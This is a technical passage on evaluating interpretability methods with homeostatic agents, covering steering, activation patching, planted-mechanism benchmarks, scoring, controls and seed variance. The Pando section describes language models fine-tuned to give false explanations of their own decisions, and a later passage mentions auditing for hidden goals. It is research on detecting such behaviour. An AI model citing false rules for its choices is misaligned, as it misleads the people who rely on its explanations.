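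If behaviour doesn't change after erasure, the information may still be there. A nonlinear computation could recover it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that the guarantee covers the data as a whole but not each group. For example, a unit could rise with hydration when the set point is 3 and fall with hydration when it is 7. The two trends could cancel out overall, yet a network that also reads the light could still use the unit. Before concluding that the network doesn't use hydration, the tester should train new probes separately for each set point, including a small nonlinear one.

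### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction. To make a sated agent act hungry, the tester subtracts the average activations at energy 5 from the average at energy 3 and adds the difference to the agent's current activations. The two sets of recordings should match in location, set points and the other levels. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE erasure when the activations have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation with one another.

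The tester can also vary the size of the change. If adding the full difference to the activations makes the agent add energy four times, adding half of it should make the agent add energy twice, and subtracting the full difference should make it remove energy four times. A proportional response would be hard to explain as general disruption.

The usual control is to steer the activations by the same distance in a random direction. This is a weak control because, in 128 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction, so steering along it will nearly always leave the energy signal almost unchanged. Steering by the same distance along the salt direction is a stronger control, because the network's activations vary along it.

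Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a robot-control model while it operated a simulated arm. They chose units whose output weights favoured words such as "fast" or "slow" and set their activations to a fixed value. The arm moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. For "up" units, editing them in every layer gave an average displacement of 0.098, compared with 0.086 for only the late layers and 0.007 for only the early layers. A researcher who had edited only the early layers might have concluded that the units did nothing.

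### What a closed loop does to an edit

Most interchange experiments on language models check a single output. An agent's output changes its next input, so the effect of an edit also depends on how long the edit lasts. The table gives the predictions for an agent whose energy and set point are both 5.

| Edit | While the gauge is blank | After a true gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lower stored energy by 2, once | Agent adds four times and stops at a true level of 7 | Agent removes the surplus and returns to 5 |
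| At every step, make the action output read energy as 2 too low | Agent adds four times and stops at 7 | Agent stays at 7 |
| Fix the energy signal at 3 at every step | Agent keeps adding until it reaches 10 | Agent stays at 10 |

An agent that never stops eating may therefore be responding correctly to the third kind of edit.

Repeated steering edits can also accumulate in a recurrent network. If 90% of an edit survives each step, adding the same amount at every step produces a total change that approaches ten times the intended one. If the whole edit survives, the change keeps growing. To hold the network's estimate of stored energy 2 too low when 90% survives, the tester can subtract 2 at the first step and 0.2 at each later step.

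New observations can undo an edit. If an agent has no memory and always sees its gauge, an edit lasts for only one step. In the three-variable world, energy readings appear at random on 2% of steps, so a 30-step test has a 45% chance of including at least one. The tester should first run the test with these readings turned off, then show one at a chosen step to see whether the agent corrects itself.

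How long an edit lasts can help show whether the network keeps the edited variable in memory or recalculates it at each step. The set-point light is always on, so an edit to the set point will probably disappear at the next step. An edit to the error might disappear too, if the network recalculates the error from the stored level and the light. The agent would then take one step towards the food and turn back. If it completes the trip, the edit probably changed something that the network keeps in memory.

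*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that recurrent memory can carry an edit forward. Liu and Chen trained networks with 192 hidden units to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They first confirmed that the networks responded correctly when the normal input showed an object with a different velocity; the equivalent check for a homeostatic agent would be a false gauge reading. They then recorded how 1,024 such velocity changes altered the hidden state and kept the four main directions of change. A separate linear formula calculated how far to move along each direction for a requested change in velocity.

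A single edit along those four directions put a network on the new trajectory for 12 steps, with no further edits or observations. Editing only one or two directions wasn't enough. The procedure met all the criteria in two of three newly trained networks, while random edits of the same size failed in all three. The effect quickly spread to other directions, and in linear approximations of the network's next step, only about 2% to 3% of it stayed in the original four. A researcher who checked only those four might think the edit had faded while it was still controlling the predictions.

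Edits to an object's position gave weaker evidence. They passed the basic accuracy test in all three networks examined, but so did random edits and no edit at all. The networks also received no new observations and took no actions, so even the successful velocity edits were not tested in a closed loop.

In a closed loop, the edited agent's movement also changes what it observes, so once it reaches the food, it may eat because it is there and not because of the edit. The tester can check this by forcing an unedited, sated agent along the same path and then releasing it. If that agent also eats, the edit explains only why the edited agent went to the food.

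### Why 456 patches had no effect

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between readable information and successful control. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, text maps of grids 7 to 15 squares wide and asked it to walk to a goal. The maps showed the model's position, the goal and the walls.

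A nonlinear probe on the model's activations identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On 11-by-11 grids, it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The estimated positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model's moves were fairly consistent with the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map.

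Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, and kept only pairs that the model handled correctly. They copied activations from one run into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, using those from the whole grid text, the changed squares, or the points just before and just after the reasoning. The chosen move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

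Copying all the layers at once did change the move. The appendix reports that this always worked, but the main text limits the effect to the grid text and the token just before the action. In a further 144 runs, the move stayed the same, as it should have, but a patch with no effect would also pass that control.

The researchers conclude that the information behind the model's choice is spread across layers, so a probe can read it at one layer but an edit there can't control the choice. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. A patch at one layer leaves the original information in earlier layers, and the model may already have used it when processing later parts of the text. The paper also notes that the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its written reasoning, so if the patched runs kept the original reasoning, the model could have copied the move from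 there. Makelov and colleagues mention that a network may hold a second copy of a feature, or have backup components that take over when an edit changes the first copy. And some of the information the probes read may play no part in the choice.

The number of runs also overstates the evidence. Four places in the text, three layers and two directions of copying make 24 combinations. If the researchers tried every combination on each pair of grids, the 456 runs came from 19 pairs. A particular patch that changed nothing in 19 pairs could still work on up to about 15% of such pairs.

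A homeostatic agent could help distinguish between these explanations, because it writes no reasoning and has no record of its levels to reread while the gauges are blank. The designer would train a version with two recurrent layers, then copy the energy signal in one layer or both.

| Explanation | Energy copied in one layer | Energy copied in both layers | Test that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
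| Each layer holds part of the signal | Agent corrects part of the imposed error | Agent corrects all of it | Erasing energy from either layer impairs regulation |
| One layer backs up the other | Little or no change | Agent corrects all of it | Erasing energy from one layer does little harm |
| The network rereads its input | Works while the gauge is blank | Works while the gauge is blank | Both edits fail when the gauge is on |
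| The readable signal is unused | No change | No change | Copying both complete hidden states still changes the moves |

Edits to salt should produce the result in the last row, since the agent has no reason to act on salt even though a probe may read it from both layers. If edits to energy produce similar results in an agent that regulates energy, the network must be using some other signal, and the tester should look for that signal before concluding that the method is at fault.

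## Scoring interpretability methods against the known answer

Some of the known answers about a homeostatic agent are more certain than others. The environment logs the agent's hydration at every step, so a tester can check any estimate of it exactly. But the reward function doesn't determine where the network stores this value, so the tester can't look up the location. Benchmark designers should therefore score each question separately and state how sure they are of each answer.

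### Five things to score

| Task | Ground truth | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Name the regulated variables among the decoys | Results of the disturbance tests | High, unless the agent regulates a proxy that nobody tested |
| Estimate their levels | The environment's log | Exact for the true level, less so for the agent's own estimate |
| Recover the set points | The reward function and the level the agent holds | Exact in the reward, measured in behaviour |
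| Locate the activations that carry each variable | The wiring of a hand-built controller | Exact in the controller, unknown in a trained agent |
| Predict behaviour after an edit | What the edited agent does | Exact, apart from randomness in the agent's choices |

When an agent settles away from the rewarded value, as Dulberg and colleagues' agents did, the set-point task has two possible answers, the rewarded value and the level the agent holds. If an agent with a set point of 5 holds its level at 4.8, the score should use 4.8, since the method is supposed to explain the agent rather than the reward.

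Location is the hardest task to score. Swapping two of a network's 128 hidden units along with all their connections leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, as does any other reordering, so one reward function fits a vast number of arrangements. Interventions can show that a proposed location affects behaviour, but the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. In a trained agent, a tester can therefore score how well an edit at that location works, but not whether the location is the only right one.

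For the prediction task, the tester could copy a random quarter of the activations from one moment into another. The method then uses the edited activations to predict which station the agent will visit first and how often it will press "add". The method isn't allowed to run the edited network, because that would reveal the answer without explaining anything. This task also covers effects that develop over many steps. *RolloutFaith* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of world models don't measure how a single change to an internal representation affects later predictions.

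*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) offers a precedent for scoring location and explanation separately. Its benchmark contains 84 circuits (parts of a network that together carry out a task) with 163 labelled components. The benchmark gives the location of each circuit and scores only the explanation of what each component does, so a mistake about location can't affect the score.

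### Benchmarks with a built-in answer

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing explanation techniques in reinforcement learning. But *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) still describes ground-truth explanations as absent. Researchers who study language models have gone further by putting a known mechanism into the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two ways to do this: compiling a program into the weights, or forcing the network to follow a chosen structure during training.

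*Tracr* (2023) is a compiler of this kind. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so the designer knows what every part does. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the resulting weights and activations are zero and that features never overlap, whereas in trained networks they often seem to. A method that works on these networks could therefore fail on ordinary ones.

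Interchange intervention training produces more natural weights. The designer draws a causal diagram of the computation and matches each variable to part of the network. During training, the algorithm copies one part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the same swap in the diagram, and penalizes the network if its output differs from the diagram's. Gupta and colleagues found that parts with no match in the diagram could still influence the output, because training never intervened on them. Their stricter version also swaps activations in those parts and penalizes any effect on the output. They used it to train 86 small transformers.

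The benchmark separated two methods that earlier work on a few tasks could not. ACDC, which finds circuits by intervening on connections, beat a method that learns which parts to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). But the planted circuits may be "not entirely true", because some outputs changed when Gupta and colleagues set activations outside them to zero. The training also left very small gradients, which may explain why two methods that rely on gradients did poorly. So the way a designer plants a circuit can favour some methods over others.

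*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one model with a planted mechanism and four ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, the researchers had to start from a hypothesis about the mechanism, such as that Llama-3.1 carries the one when it adds. If it does, copying the "no carry" signal from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change its answer from 42 to 32. At the best location that distributed alignment search found, the model gave the predicted answer 65% of the time. The other 35% could reflect a weakness in the search, or the model may not add that way. A planted mechanism would rule out the second explanation.

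### Pando

*Pando* plants a rule in a language model without specifying how the model should compute it. Each rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. *Pando* fine-tunes Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no according to each tree, and keeps only models that are right more than 95% of the time. Of the 720 resulting models, a third also learn to explain their answers truthfully, a third learn no explanations, and a third learn to cite a false rule based on other fields.

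A separate language model acted as the investigator. It received ten of a model's answers, plus the output of one interpretability method, and predicted that model's answers to the remaining 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of these predictions that were correct.

| What the investigator received | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
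| Also the model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching helped most. It uses modified gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to an answer. Apart from the two gradient methods, none of the main white-box methods improved on the ten answers alone by more than half a point. When the models' answers were truthful, asking them directly worked better than any white-box method.

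The designers also used F1 to score which fields the investigator named. F1 combines precision, the share of named fields that were right, with recall, the share of right fields that were named. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. On four-field trees, the investigator's precision was 80.8% but its recall was only 46.2%, so most of the fields it named were right, but it missed more than half of the right fields.

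A simple program did surprisingly well without looking inside the models. It generated 200,000 random trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers, and took a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, beating plain gradients in two of them. The program had an advantage because it was designed around the fact that the rule was a tree, but a homeostatic benchmark should give its behavioural baseline similar help.

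The designers' analysis shows why most methods failed. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens was detecting what was in the input instead of what mattered to the decision. A similar confusion would arise if researchers took a probe that detects salt as evidence of a need for salt.

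### What homeostatic agents add and give up

Each *Pando* model makes a single yes-or-no decision about a fixed input. A homeostatic agent acts in a closed loop, so a method has to explain how the agent corrects an error over many steps. The agent's levels are also continuous, so a tester can measure how far off a method's estimate is, not just whether it is right. If the true level is 5, an estimate of 4.8 is much better than an estimate of 2.

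The drawback is less certainty about the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues know which parts of their networks should carry each variable. *Pando* specifies which fields should matter but doesn't assume that the model stores an explicit tree. The designer of a homeostatic environment has to measure what the agent regulates and usually can't know how the network does it.

Strict interchange training could restore some of this certainty. The designer would train the agent's network to match a controller with separate variables for energy, hydration and their set points. The network would then contain a mechanism chosen by the designer and still act in a closed loop. But it would not have learned that mechanism from reward, so it should supplement the ordinary agents.

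### Positive and negative controls

A hand-built controller is the best positive control for location. It estimates energy, hydration and salt, updates the estimates at every step, and replaces each one with its gauge's reading whenever there is one. It compares the energy and hydration estimates with their set points but never uses the salt estimate. It then walks to the station for whichever quantity has the larger error and raises or lowers that quantity until the error is below 0.25.

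To make the search harder, the designer can spread the three estimates over 128 activations:

h = energy × q₁ + hydration × q₂ + salt × q₃

The list of activations is h, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are random unit vectors at right angles to one another. The controller reads its energy level by projecting h onto q₁. A tester can score a method's proposed energy direction by its cosine with q₁, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a random guess. The method should also find that the controller stores its salt level but doesn't act on it. These activations are even tidier than those of a compiled program, so passing this test is a minimum requirement.

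A network with random weights serves as a negative control. If it fails the disturbance tests, an interpretability method should report no regulated variables. A probe may still read a recent gauge value from the network, so the tester should penalize a method only for claiming that the network regulates or uses that variable.

In the modular agent of Dulberg and colleagues, each of four networks serves one need, so the designer partly knows where each need is handled. But all four networks receive the levels of all four needs, so decoding a level from a network doesn't show that the network serves that need. A better test is to have the method match networks to needs by how each network's action values respond to each level. A random matching gets one right on average and has a 1 in 24 chance of getting all four right. The designer should confirm the answer key by letting each network choose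 the moves alone and checking which level it corrects.

The scoring formulas need controls too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested common scores for sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. One score measures how well removing an autoencoder's features rids a probe of a misleading association. On this score, a perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. At another setting, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Before scoring any method, testers should therefore check that the formula ranks a perfect set of answers above copies with swapped variables, noisy levels and random directions.

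### A worked score sheet

The results in this example are invented. An agent regulates four needs (energy, hydration, temperature and rest) and ignores four decoys (salt, iron, oil and sand). A broad probe reports any variable it can read accurately from the network. A filtered probe reports a variable only if editing its signal changes the agent's moves.

The third competitor learns only from behaviour in ordinary episodes, including the logged levels, and has no access to activations. *CausalXRL* (2026) builds a similar model, which predicts a trained agent's actions without claiming to recover its internal computations.

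| Measure | Broad probe | Filtered probe | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs named, out of 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Decoys named as needs, out of 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Average error in the four levels | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Average error in the held levels | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cosine with the true direction in the hand-built controller | 0.70 | 0.92 | Cannot answer |
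| Edits predicted correctly, out of 200 | 124 | 148 | 80 |

The broad probe estimates levels much better but misidentifies two decoys as needs. The filtered probe misses rest, so the tester must decide how to score a missing answer. Averaging over only the three variables it named would give an error of 0.9, but would reward it for omitting a hard variable. The error in the table instead includes a guess of 5 for rest, which is off by 2.5 on average when levels are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The overall error is (3 × 0.9 + 2.5)/4, or 1.3.

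The behavioural baseline gets a perfect score for naming needs. This is no surprise, because the answer key itself comes from behaviour and ordinary episodes show which levels the agent restores after random jumps. It also finds the held levels simply by averaging the log. *Pando*'s designers prove a general limit that applies here. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent regulates salt, looking inside can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

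√(I/2)

where I is the information that the method's output adds about the answer, beyond what the behaviour already provides. If behaviour settles the question, I is zero and so is the possible gain. Naming needs can therefore expose a bad method, but it can't show that a good one was worth using. A tester could make the task more demanding by giving every competitor only a few minutes of behaviour, as *Pando* does with its ten answers.

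The baseline does badly on levels because a script chooses the moves in the test episodes, so the episodes contain few clues about the agent's needs. It also has no access to the edits and always predicts no change, which is correct for the 80 edits that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Of the other 120, the broad probe predicts 54 correctly and the filtered probe 72. Testers should report results for those 120 separately, because including more edits that don't affect behaviour could raise every method's score.

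Adding the rows into one total would hide the trade-off between the methods. On naming alone, the broad probe makes two false detections and the filtered probe misses one need. The filtered probe is better if a false detection is more than half as bad as a miss. An auditor looking for hidden goals might accept many false detections to avoid a miss, while a researcher who wants to edit a network would probably prefer the filtered probe.

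One agent is also far too little evidence. A random choice of six of the eight variables would include all four needs 21% of the time, and a random choice of three would contain only needs 7% of the time. If the filtered probe had also named one decoy, its F1 would have dropped to 0.75, below the broad probe's score.

### Blinding, tuning and luck

The tester should replace the variables' names with codes and choose new needs and decoys for each agent. There are 70 ways to choose four needs from eight variables, so a method can't succeed by always picking the same ones. Developers should submit their lists, levels and predictions before anyone opens the answer key.

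MIB already withholds some of its test data. Developers tune their methods on public examples, then upload the results for scoring on a private set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that used this procedure. For one task, the private set contains names and objects that appear in neither the public training nor the public test data. A homeostatic benchmark should also withhold whole environments, because testing a method on new episodes from the same agent doesn't show whether it works on other agents. The withheld environments should have different grid sizes, numbers of variables, drive functions and network types.

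In two automated searches, the results of tuning only partly carried over to new tests. In *Pando*, an AI agent tried 78 ways of combining interpretability tools over about 25 hours. The final version beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on the car-buying models used for tuning, by 1.4 points on other topics, and by 0.8 points on models with false explanations. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI agents designed prediction models to score well on tests of how interpretable they were. Some of the models did much worse on new tests. After the researchers excluded those, scores on the old and new tests had a correlation of 0.65.

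Settings can even reverse a ranking on the same benchmark. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Of the five types trained for the paper, Matryoshka matched the true features best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four types on the same benchmark with their own settings, Matryoshka came last, with a match of 0.31 to 0.38. Plain TopK, which was not among the original five, scored 0.64 to 0.83. The two papers also used slightly different measures, so settings may not fully explain the reversal. Testers should give every method the same tuning budget and publish the settings.

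Random seeds can matter as much as the choice of method. Chanin trained four similar autoencoders from three seeds each, and on several scores each seed produced a different winner. He also estimated how large a difference has to be before it means anything. If five repeated evaluations of one method have a standard deviation of s, two methods with one evaluation each must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

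For a standard deviation of 0.03, that is 0.12, twice the F1 gap between the two invented probes. This covers only noise in the evaluation, so a homeostatic benchmark should also include many trained agents and runs of each method from several seeds.

### Would the rankings hold for large models?

Small tests are useful mainly because failing them is informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, because a sparse autoencoder that can't recover features from data built to suit it has little chance on a real language model. Gupta and colleagues and *Pando* make similar arguments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on artificial data also reproduced five patterns that researchers had seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders found good features despite reconstructing the activations poorly.

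Some broad conclusions also hold across benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features located variables no better than raw activations, and *Pando* found no reliable benefit from such features. Gradient-based methods ranked near the top in both. The two benchmarks use different tasks and measures, so this agreement is unlikely to result from one scoring formula.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) argues that the controlled settings of InterpBench, MIB and similar benchmarks limit what these benchmarks can reveal about frontier models. Gupta and colleagues partly agree, because each of their networks does only one job while a language model does many.

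MIB allows a more direct check because it scores the same methods on a model with a known circuit and on ordinary language models. All the models in this comparison complete sentences like "John gave an apple to" with the right name. The table shows rank correlations calculated from the published scores of ten methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
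|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection one at a time, causes much of the disagreement. It came first on GPT-2 but last on the known circuit, where it did worse than random scores (0.28 against 0.44). Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may have hurt its results. The measures also differ: the known-circuit score measures whether a method found the right connections, while the other scores compare the circuit's behaviour with the full model's. And with only ten methods, a correlation of at least 0.65, positive or negative, occurs by chance about one time in 20. Arad and colleagues' later results don't settle the question, because they include no known-circuit scores for the new methods.

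Exact patching also fits the lower-bound argument poorly, since it failed the small test but did well on a larger model. Sparse autoencoders could be another such case, because they are designed for networks with many more features than units, and a homeostatic agent with 128 units may need to track only a handful of quantities. Gupta and colleagues left them out of their evaluation for a similar reason.

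Large differences between methods are more likely to carry over to larger systems than small ones. Chanin found that different scores ranked very different autoencoders in a broadly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for similar autoencoders. If scores disagree that much about the same language model, a small lead on a homeostatic agent is no basis for choosing a method for a much larger system. Repeatedly reporting unused variables as needs is a more worrying result, because *Pando* found much the same mistake in a language model with 2 billion parameters.

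Researchers could test this directly by running ten or more methods on homeostatic agents, *Pando* and MIB, and comparing the rankings. They could start with a smaller test that compares the rankings on agents with 128 and 512 units, then on the larger recurrent agents in ForageWorld. If the order of the methods changes across these agents, there is little reason to expect it to hold in a language model.
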